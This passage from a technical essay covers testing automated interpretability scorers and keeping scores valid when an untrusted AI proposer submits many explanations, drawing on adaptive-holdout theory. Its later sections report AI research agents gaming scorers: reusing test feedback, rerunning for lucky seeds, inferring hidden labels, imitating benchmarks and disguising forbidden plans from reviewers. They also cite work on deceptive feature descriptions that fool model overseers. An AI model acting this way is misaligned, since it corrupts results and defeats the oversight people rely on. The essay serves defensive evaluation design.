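The scoring models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen gave the inactive passages the same distribution of marks as the active ones, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B, one of the scoring models, did as well as before. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used the position clue, since it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark, though such passages may also be harder to judge. Still, a score of 0.838 can't show that a model used the explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation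 scores higher. A scorer trained on passages with these clues could also learn them. A small network that Chen trained without any explanations scored 83% as high as the same network trained with them.

Chen then removed the position clue by cutting 64-token windows from web text, with the peak at a random place, and adding some windows chosen at random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. For each token, it rated how well the token fitted the explanation. Over 49 features, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the real explanation, and 0.013 when it read a shuffled one. An open model with 8 billion parameters got 0.194 and 0.019. Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's cropped passages, at 0.478, but the middle-token rule beat it there. So the lower score is the better evidence. (Most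 of the drop came from the longer windows, as a separate experiment showed, and not from the loss of the clue.)

These results concern the level of the scores and do not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Features that scored high on the cropped passages also tended to score high on the new ones, and a preregistered test did not show that the clue had changed the order. But that test was not very sensitive, since it also missed a clue that Chen had planted.

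### An acceptance test

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it passes two comparisons. Users can apply them as follows:

1. Before scoring, write down some rules that use only the construction of the test items, such as token positions, the number of marks or the order of the passages.
2. Run the scorer with the real explanation, run the rules on the same items, and note the best rule's score.
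3. Run the scorer again with shuffled explanations, meaning ones written for other features or heads.
4. Treat the score as evidence only if the real explanation beats the best rule and the shuffled explanations do not.

In symbols, with S(e) for the score of the real explanation, S(ẽ) for a shuffled one and S_G for the best rule, the condition is

$$S(e) > S_G \ge S(\tilde e)$$

Suppose a language model scores the explanation of the attention head, "this head looks for nearby words and for earlier copies of the current word". The model is given 1,000 pairs of tokens, each pair from a different text, and judges whether the head's attention score is high for each pair. Half of the pairs have high scores. A rule that ignores the explanation could answer "yes" whenever the tokens are at most two positions apart. If 60% of the high-scoring pairs and 4% of the low-scoring pairs are that close,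 the rule's balanced accuracy is (0.60 + 0.96)/2 = 0.78. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| Real gloss | Best rule | Shuffled glosses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.70 | Fails: a rule does better |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Fails: any gloss will do |

The second outcome could arise if the pipeline drew nearly all its low pairs from distant tokens. In the third, the scorer is probably relying on general knowledge. Many heads attend to nearby or repeated words, so a model can guess well regardless of the gloss. With 1,000 independent pairs, each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so these gaps are much too large to be chance.

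Users can also calculate the most that a clue could be worth. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the clue among the items whose correct answer is "yes" and "no". For any rule that uses only the clue,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\left(1 + P_+(\text{yes}) - P_-(\text{yes})\right) \le \tfrac12\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions are identical, TV is zero and no such rule can beat 0.5. For the attention head, users can make the distributions identical by choosing low pairs with the same distances as the high ones.

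When the distances are matched, the gloss gets no credit for correctly stating that the head favors nearby tokens. Matched pairs are a good test of the half of the gloss about repetition, but testing the half about nearness requires unmatched pairs and a comparison with glosses written for other heads. Those heads should behave differently from this one, because a borrowed gloss that happens to be true of this head will deservedly score well.

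Formulas need these comparisons too, because a formula's score always depends on the formula but may not depend on anything particular to the head. Normalized error compares the formula with a constant guess, which is easy to beat if most heads favor nearby tokens. A single distance curve fitted to many heads at once is a harder baseline. In Hayes and colleagues' study of GPT-2, a program written for some other head usually fitted a head better than its own program did, so a good fit alone was weak evidence that the pipeline had identified what that head does.

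### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A score can depend fully on the explanation and still measure the wrong thing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of pets. The test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* here is the share of the activating pictures that fit the description, and *precision* is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron. *Intersection over union* is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

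| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on recall, and "cat" gets one on precision. Only the last measure scores "pet" above both. A common check is to show people the examples that activate a neuron most and ask whether a description fits them, but this measures only recall.

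Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of a metric. The first randomly removes half of the correct labels, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds wrong labels until the number of labels doubles, which makes it too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both tests. They tried 18 metrics on simulated neurons and on neurons in vision and language models. To pass, a metric's score had to drop for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Plain accuracy failed both tests because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, and these dominate the result. AUC, a common way to report fuzzing and detection scores, dropped for only 59% of real neurons in the second test.

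A good metric can become unreliable when the samples are poorly chosen. In their study of GPT-2's neurons, Bills and colleagues computed the correlation on a mixture of the most active passages and random ones. With this kind of sampling, correlation detected the wrong labels for only 60% of neurons, compared with over 99% on uniformly random samples. A proposer can exploit such a weakness by submitting descriptions like "attends to earlier words", which fit every strong example and exclude almost nothing. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a metric and does not prove that it is sound.

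### True descriptions of random networks

An explanation can accurately describe when a feature activates, and so deserve a high score, without showing anything about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies that had random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on both, had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest models.

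In a control condition, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell close to chance, so the scorer was not simply accepting every explanation. The random networks did contain simple patterns. Their features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, judging by how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. An explanation such as "the word *return*" may be true of a feature in a random network, and it is easy to score.

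In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomized part of the autoencoder, fixing either the directions of its features or their activation patterns at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good for editing the network's behavior. Both studies show that the average score isn't enough to tell whether trained autoencoders find anything of interest. Neither shows that they find nothing, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion.

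The equivalent control for the attention head is to run the whole pipeline on the same head in a copy of the model with random weights. If the proposer finds a law for the copy that fits just as well, the fit probably comes from the text or the network's architecture, not from anything the head learned.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid part of the problem by rating features without generating explanations, because an explanation's score mixes the quality of the feature with the abilities of the models that write and judge the text. Their approach is useful for comparing autoencoders, but it doesn't help users decide whether to accept an explanation a proposer has already submitted.

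### Unstable scores and disagreeing explainers

The same feature can also get quite different scores under different settings. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

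where the first variance is between features and the second is within a feature as the settings change. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score. They call anything below 0.5 poor. In the table, "simulation" is the original method of guessing the activation at each token, and each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
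|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrase of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Drawing new examples from the same texts made simulation scores useless for telling features apart. For every metric except fuzzing, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning still changed its fuzzing score. These problems were not visible in the averages. For example, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text.

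These four settings together affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did, on every metric and in both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Published comparisons between autoencoders may therefore partly reflect differences in the pipelines.

Some of the instability is legitimate. A feature may behave differently in Wikipedia articles and in computer code, though this can't explain why scores differed between two collections of general web text. The intraclass correlation is also low when the features in a sample are all about equally easy to explain. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only whether scores are repeatable, and a perfectly repeatable score could still come from counting marks rather than from the explanation.

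Anyone who uses a language model to score explanations should therefore fix the scoring model, the prompt and the source of the texts in advance, then score each explanation in more than one wording and on several independent draws of texts. A numerical law needs much less of this, because it has no wording to vary and the sampling guarantee already covers the draw.

Another check is to get explanations from several models and see whether they agree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system for this and tried it on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, using explanations from three models and scoring each explanation with three metrics. The models' explanations of a feature sometimes contradicted one another, and the metrics sometimes gave the same explanation conflicting scores. Three interpretability researchers used the system to sort the features into categories, labeling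 some by hand and using a classifier to extend their judgments to the rest.

Sorting a reference set of 233 features by score thresholds alone was far too lenient. It identified only 10% of the features that responded to nothing coherent and classed 58% of them as well explained. The researchers and their classifiers identified between 67% and 87% of these features, but were worse than the thresholds at recognizing well-explained ones. Each researcher's overall results were only slightly better than the thresholds', but pooling all three helped considerably. The reference labels are one author's judgment, made with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

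A score for a single explanation can miss an arbitrary gap in what a feature responds to. For example, the researchers found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations looked right, and the researchers saw the gap only when they read the two sets of examples side by side. Agreement among explainers would not have helped. Kim and colleagues warn that such agreement may reflect shared biases, and one researcher who looked at the models' consensus before the examples later reversed three judgments. When the proposer is untrusted, a second explainer is most useful for choosing which explanations a person should read.

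### Agreement with published answers

Some evaluations rate a model's explanations by whether they match what human researchers have published, instead of testing them against data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the parts of a network and describes what each part does. GPT-5 compared these descriptions with published ones for six tasks, and the agent's results looked competitive.

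For at least one task, however, Claude already knew the answers. The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right word is "Anna". Researchers have studied it in GPT-2 for years. When asked about the task without any data, Claude listed the attention heads involved, with their exact locations and roles. Nothing in the agent's earlier work had suggested this. Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and it had made mistakes. On other tasks, it could often guess a plausible answer from the prompts.

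To test whether the agent was relying on the experimental results or on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with scrambled ones in varying proportions. Performance hardly changed until scrambled results made up about 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent was using the data, since an agent relying only on memory would have done just as well with fully scrambled results. Below 70%, the agent may have been relying on memory or may have recognized the pattern despite the noise. This test is the counterpart of shuffling the explanation. It checks whether the result depends on the measurements, and anyone can run it on a proposer.

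The answer key can also be wrong. Published work describes one attention head as a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by using 84 small networks derived from known programs, so the role of each part follows from the program. They left out the sentence-completion task because models may have memorized it. Two language models graded each description, and only the lower grade counted. The best of four agents averaged 0.59 out of 1 for its descriptions of the parts, which suggests the task is hard without a published answer to recall.

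Proposing a memorized explanation is harmless when the score comes from data. If a proposer reproduces a law for the attention head from an old paper and the law predicts held-out attention scores, the law is as good as a newly discovered one.

### Good formulas with badly fitted constants

Numerical scoring is prone to a different kind of error. When a proposer supplies the form of an equation and an optimizer supplies the constants, the score also depends on how well the optimizer fits those constants. In *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a better optimizer to refit the candidates that LLM-SR had discarded on 129 problems. Of these, 22% on average would have beaten the best equation at the time, and 66% would have in the worst run.

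The law for the attention head shows how this can happen. Suppose the optimizer starts from τ = 0.02 in

$$\hat{s} = a\,e^{-d/\tau} + b\,r$$

Even for adjacent tokens, the exponential is then e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Small changes to a or τ have no visible effect on the error, so the optimizer fits only b. The scorer then receives a formula that in effect describes only repetition, and a correct formula gets a poor score. Formulas with sines can also be fitted badly, because the error has many local minima and the optimizer stops at the nearest one.

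Wang and colleagues' remedy begins by separating out the constants that are easy to fit. For any given τ, the law is linear in a and b, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. What remains is a search over τ alone:

$$\min_{\tau}\; \Big[\min_{a,b} \sum_i \left(s_i - a\,e^{-d_i/\tau} - b\,r_i\right)^2\Big]$$

For this law, users could try a hundred values of τ. When several difficult constants remain, the method generates many starting points and keeps those whose predictions differ most, because quite different constants can produce the same curve. It then improves each one using the local slope of the errors.

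One study compared optimizers on 200 candidates that had each improved the score in a real search. BFGS, a standard optimizer, fit 70% of them much worse than the best fit any tested method found. Restarting BFGS from several points reduced this share to 54.5%, and a new optimizer reduced it to 9.5%. The median time per candidate rose from 0.16 to 0.57 seconds. Building the new optimizer into LLM-SR also improved the search. On the chemistry problems, accuracy, based on predictions within 10% of the true value, rose from 33% to 61%, but the share of equations with the right form rose only from 8% to 11%.

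Poor fitting reduces completeness but not soundness, since it can cause a good law to be rejected but won't make users believe a false one. It also makes a failed search harder to interpret. An untrusted proposer could deliberately cause poor fitting by writing a good law in a form that is hard to fit. To detect poor fitting, users can refit a random sample of rejected candidates with a stronger optimizer and many starting points. If some of them then pass, the original rejections were unreliable.

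### When to use a numerical scorer

When the proposer is untrusted, users should prefer a numerical scorer if they can write the explanation as a formula or program that outputs predictions. The scorer's arithmetic gives the same result every time, and the explanation's wording cannot affect it. Its typical mistake is a bad fit, which users can find and correct with more computation. A language model scorer's mistakes are harder to find, and an untrusted proposer may be trying to cause them. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) showed in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* that language models can write misleading feature descriptions that get past model-based overseers and score about as well as reference descriptions.

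Explanations about meaning often can't take numerical form. For example, no short formula picks out "words about returning or going back". A language model may be the only practical reader for such explanations, and its score can reasonably be used to decide which ones deserve attention if it passes the acceptance test on fresh passages. If a decision depends on the explanation, a person can turn the phrase into something a computer can apply, such as a list of words on which the feature should be active, and score the list numerically. The list will miss some correct cases and score lower than the phrase did, but its score will measure only the list.

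## Keeping the score valid over many proposals

The sampling guarantee covers a single explanation, but searches try many more, about 10,000 for LLM-SR. A scorer that rarely gives one proposal the wrong score will still give wrong scores to some when there are thousands, and a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring proposals tends to keep those scored too high.

### How search defeats a reliable scorer

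Suppose 20% of a proposer's explanations are good, and the scorer accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 180 good ones and 8 bad ones, so an accepted proposal is good about 96% of the time.

Suppose a proposer submits 200 explanations and all of them are bad. If the scorer's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The scorer's error rate hasn't changed, but the earlier 96% figure depended on a steady supply of good proposals. Even an honest proposer can produce few good explanations on a hard problem. If only 1% of its proposals are good, an accepted one has just a 48% chance of being good.

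A hostile proposer also does not choose its errors at random. The 1% is an average over the bad explanations someone used to test the scorer. It could mean that each bad explanation has a 1% chance of passing because of lucky samples, or that 1% of bad explanations exploit a flaw in the scorer and pass every time. A proposer that can exploit such a flaw passes at the first attempt, whatever the average is. Larger samples and restricted feedback protect only against lucky passes.

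### Proposals fixed in advance

The bound for one explanation, 2e^(−2nε²), extends easily to k of them. The probability that at least one measured loss is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2k·e^(−2nε²). This step, the union bound, is valid even if the scorer uses the same samples for all of them. Keeping the total at or below δ requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

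With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, one proposal needs 6,623 samples and 10,000 proposals need about 18,100. The increase is less than threefold because the required sample size grows logarithmically with k, the number of proposals. If the sample size stays at 6,623, each bad law has a probability of up to 0.005 of passing. With 200 bad laws there is then no guarantee, because the bound on the probability that at least one passes reaches 1.

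Nobody has to write down the k proposals in advance, as long as someone could have listed, before the draw, every explanation the proposer might submit. A restricted grammar provides such a list. Suppose a law for the attention head can have up to ten symbols from a set of sixteen (one of them a blank) and three constants, each rounded to one of 1,024 values. The grammar then contains 2⁷⁰ laws, and the formula gives a required sample size of about 67,000.

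After that, the proposer can submit as many laws as it likes and see any feedback, because the bound already covers all of them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe this as the classical approach. It would work even if the proposer had read the held-out texts, since with 99% probability no law in the grammar scores more than 0.02 better on them than its true average. The bound weakens as the grammar allows more laws, which is another reason to limit the length of formulas and the precision of their constants. Arbitrary Python programs allow far too many laws for the bound to be useful.

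### Proposals that respond to feedback

If users cannot count the possible explanations, they can count the possible feedback. Suppose the scorer returns b bits after each proposal, for T rounds. With one-bit answers, the proposer has one possible first proposal, two possible second proposals (one for each answer) and four possible third ones. Over three rounds that makes seven, and over T rounds of b bits it is always fewer than 2^(bT). If the proposer makes random choices, the same count applies to each way they could turn out. Putting 2^(bT) in place of k gives

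$$n \;\ge\; \frac{bT\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A thousand one-bit answers need about 870,000 samples, while a thousand scores with five decimals, at about 17 bits each, would need 14.7 million. Coarse feedback requires fewer samples because the samples can influence later proposals only through the answers, and shorter answers carry less information about the samples.

The proposer learns less than one bit per answer if nearly all the answers are "no". Dwork and colleagues use this fact in SparseValidate, a method that stops answering after a set number of positive results. If a gate closes permanently after its fifth "yes", a thousand rounds allow about 8 trillion different proposals, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The table gives the samples needed for 1,000 proposals, again with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01.

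| What the proposer learns | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all the proposals are in | 15,300 |
| Yes or no, ending at the first yes | 15,300 |
| Yes or no, ending at the fifth yes | 43,800 |
| Yes or no, without a limit | 873,000 |
| A score with five decimals | 14.7 million |

The first two rows are equal because a proposer that has received only rejections is still submitting the same list of proposals it would have submitted anyway.

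Everything that reaches the proposer counts as feedback, including error messages, a shared log, and changes people make to the prompt after seeing which laws passed. A second run on the same held-out data continues the count from the first.

Users can avoid the counting by drawing new samples for every proposal. For 1,000 proposals this takes about 15 million samples in total, which may be feasible if a sample means running a small language model on a short text, but is infeasible if each sample is a laboratory measurement.

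### The reusable holdout

These bounds describe the worst case, but even a proposer that is not hostile can seriously inflate the score. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% accuracy on the held-out set. A proposer that tries thousands of extra terms for the attention head and keeps those that improve the held-out score would make the same mistake.

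Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a way to reuse a held-out set. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as the average loss of a law, and the procedure computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with noise added. After a fixed number of such disagreements, it stops answering. The noise keeps any single held-out sample from having much effect on the answers. This property, called differential privacy, limits how far later proposals can adapt to the particular samples. In the simulation, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true 50%. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

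In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of samples n, provided that the number of overfitted proposals grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitted proposals as a weakness, which matters here because a hostile proposer can deliberately submit overfitted laws until the budget is used up. With the constants in the proof, 1,000 checks at ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01 would need about 50 million samples for each overfitted proposal in the budget. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and note that they did not intend the proof's values for direct use. For a pipeline with a thousand proposals, a simple gate that closes after a few passes gives a better guarantee.

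### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a leaderboard score each time. It demonstrates an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combination scores well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other data. On an ordinary leaderboard, this inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples used for scoring, so four times as many submissions double it.

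The Ladder withholds most of this information. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.02 the announced score can improve only about fifty times, however many submissions arrive. Counting the possible histories, as for the one-bit gate, shows that the error is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). By the same count, keeping the announced best loss within 0.04 of the true one takes about 800,000 samples for 1,000 proposals and 1.1 million for 100,000. With unlimited yes-or-no answers, 100,000 proposals would need 87 million samples, although that figure is for a tighter error tolerance of 0.02. No method can bring the error below the order of √(ln k/n), even for proposals fixed in advance.

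Choosing the margin is awkward in practice, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. A submission must beat the current best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-item differences between the two submissions' losses. They have no proof for this version, but it stayed accurate under the attack with 4,000 test labels. They also ran 1,785 submissions from a real competition through this version, and the ranking barely changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the restriction would have done almost no harm to honest entrants.

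The Ladder assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with M accounts, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to M. The same applies to a pipeline that runs several proposers in parallel and gives each its own record of best scores. It is better to keep one record for all of them, particularly if the proposers share their findings.

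### Nine automated researchers and one score

Anthropic has run two large experiments in which language models proposed ways of training a model and each proposal received a score. Selection affects these proposals in the same way that it affects explanations.

In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the *performance gap recovered*, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would give 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked and get the score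 back.

Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But they had used the test scores throughout, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively made the test set a validation set. The results on other data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary from April, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems, about twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programming. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 in development and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect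 that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences caused this, and they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale. It does show that a high development score does not guarantee an improvement in production.

The agents also exploited the scoring in several ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers; for example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. Some trained repeatedly with different random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Some worked out hidden labels from small changes in the score. On the programming task, some ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

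Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits. Limiting submissions does little if each answer still carries many bits, and some exploits hardly depend on the answers.

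Finding lucky seeds and recovering labels both depend on feedback, so a coarse gate would make them much harder. For example, changing a single label rarely moves a proposal across a threshold. But a method that exploits patterns in the data, such as by picking the most common answer, scores well on every sample from the same source, so even a larger sample won't expose the problem. The mathematics and programming tasks each had a second test set with harder or otherwise unfamiliar problems, and methods that relied on the patterns did well on those too.

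### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models. The behaviors included deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with users' false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behavior, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

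The scoring was much harder to exploit than in April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they never saw the test questions. Three to five benchmarks measured each behavior. For each benchmark, the scorer computed what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. A language model read each method's code before the code ran, and the agents had to describe the method in writing before they saw any results. Another benchmark stayed hidden throughout. The last check was Petri, a tool that uses language models to hold conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and to rate the responses.

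The best methods covered from 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) to 96% (for *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the measure of a goal instead of the goal). The top method improved on the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in nearly all the Petri conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviors for which the researchers submitted ideas. But each researcher had one attempt and saw no scores, whereas each winning method was the best of about 150.

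Chen and colleagues point out that choosing the best of 150 proposals biases the result upward. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, which guarantees a score only to within 16 percentage points (at δ = 0.01), even for 150 proposals fixed in advance. Luck cannot plausibly explain the 82% reported for deception on several benchmarks at once. The 26% for sycophancy is less secure, because for a model that starts at 50% it would mean a gain of 13 points, which is within that margin. The results on the hidden benchmark and in Petri are therefore better evidence than the headline figures. Petri is the cleaner test, because Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods but did not use Petri to select anything. Petri loses this advantage in a further experiment, where the search optimized the Petri score directly. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet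 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and covered 65% of the distance, against 72% for the released model.

Later monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. One lucky rerun reached the top three for its behavior, but no cheating attempt became a reported result.

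Another check was weaker than it sounded. The scorer rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and Anthropic's announcement said the fixes did not degrade capabilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the revised version of the study, says "largely preserving" instead and explains why. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviors, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A check that rejects a proposal only when the harm is statistically clear will let a good deal of harm through. A check on explanations should instead accept a law only when there is clear evidence that it is accurate.

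### Does an objective benchmark make the work safe?

Chen and colleagues argue that research of this kind is comparatively safe to automate. They start from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which warns that if human approval decides which work succeeds, and human judgment has systematic flaws, the errors that survive will be those reviewers are least likely to notice. In the August study, by contrast, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version says more cautiously that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance decide this, rather than open-ended human judgment.

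The argument is right about persuasion where a score is computed from a model's answers, because good writing does not change such a score. This holds only in part, since Petri and some of the August benchmarks use a language model as the judge. But the April score was just as objective, and the agents found unforeseen ways to raise it. People then had to decide which high-scoring entries were genuine. Bowkis and colleagues list that decision, whether a model is improving the thing measured or only the measure, among the tasks with no clear criterion. The selection they describe also applies to benchmarks, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will collect the errors that the benchmark misses, just as a search for approval collects the errors that reviewers miss.

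The August study got better results than April's because of its other safeguards as much as its benchmarks. It hid a benchmark, reviewed the code, and ran a final test that played no part in the selection. Even so, the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 tended to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning, which helped the monitor. A hostile proposer would try hard to avoid detection and would keep such attempts out of its written reasoning. Together, the two studies support automating this work with models like these when all the safeguards are in place, but not relying on the benchmark alone.

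A score is better evidence for a law about an attention head than for a fix for deception, because it measures the same quantity that the law claims to predict. A deception benchmark measures behavior on test questions, and people must judge what the results imply about behavior elsewhere. The remaining risks for the law are that it was selected because it scored well by chance, or that it relies on patterns peculiar to one source of texts. Users can guard against both by using different data at different stages of the search.

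### Three datasets for one search

The first dataset is for development. The proposer can see exact scores on it without limit, because detailed feedback makes the search effective. Users should assume these scores are inflated and never report them as results. It helps to combine several sources of text and score each law by the geometric mean of its improvements over a simple baseline on each source, so a law that works on only one source scores zero. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark, the results did not carry over to other tests.

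The second dataset is used for a coarse gate, which returns only pass or fail. The proposer can submit a law to the gate when the law does well in development. Before the search begins, users fix the passing threshold, the total number of submissions and the number of passes after which the gate closes. Allowing a thousand submissions and five passes requires about 44,000 texts at the accuracy used above. All proposers and all later runs share these limits. Once either limit is reached, users need new texts, because the guarantee would no longer hold if they reset the counts and reused the old ones.

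Before opening the third dataset, users apply a rule chosen in advance to pick one law from those that passed, then freeze it with its constants. The third dataset's texts should come from a different source than the first two. If the search used web pages, the final test might use novels or transcripts of speech. April's additional test sets were too similar to the original data to expose the patterns the agents had found. Users should therefore identify what could make a false law look good on web pages, such as repeated words mostly occurring close together in menus and lists, and choose texts without that feature.

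With a single frozen law, 6,623 texts are again enough, and testing three finalists raises the number only to about 8,000. The guarantee applies to the new source. A valid figure for web pages as well would require a separate sample of them, also used only once.

A true law can fail this final test, for example because the head behaves differently in dialogue. Users can then reasonably revise the law or limit its claim to web pages. But the final texts have now influenced the law, so they become development data, and the revised law needs a final dataset that nobody has used.

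## Testing whether the proposer is holding back

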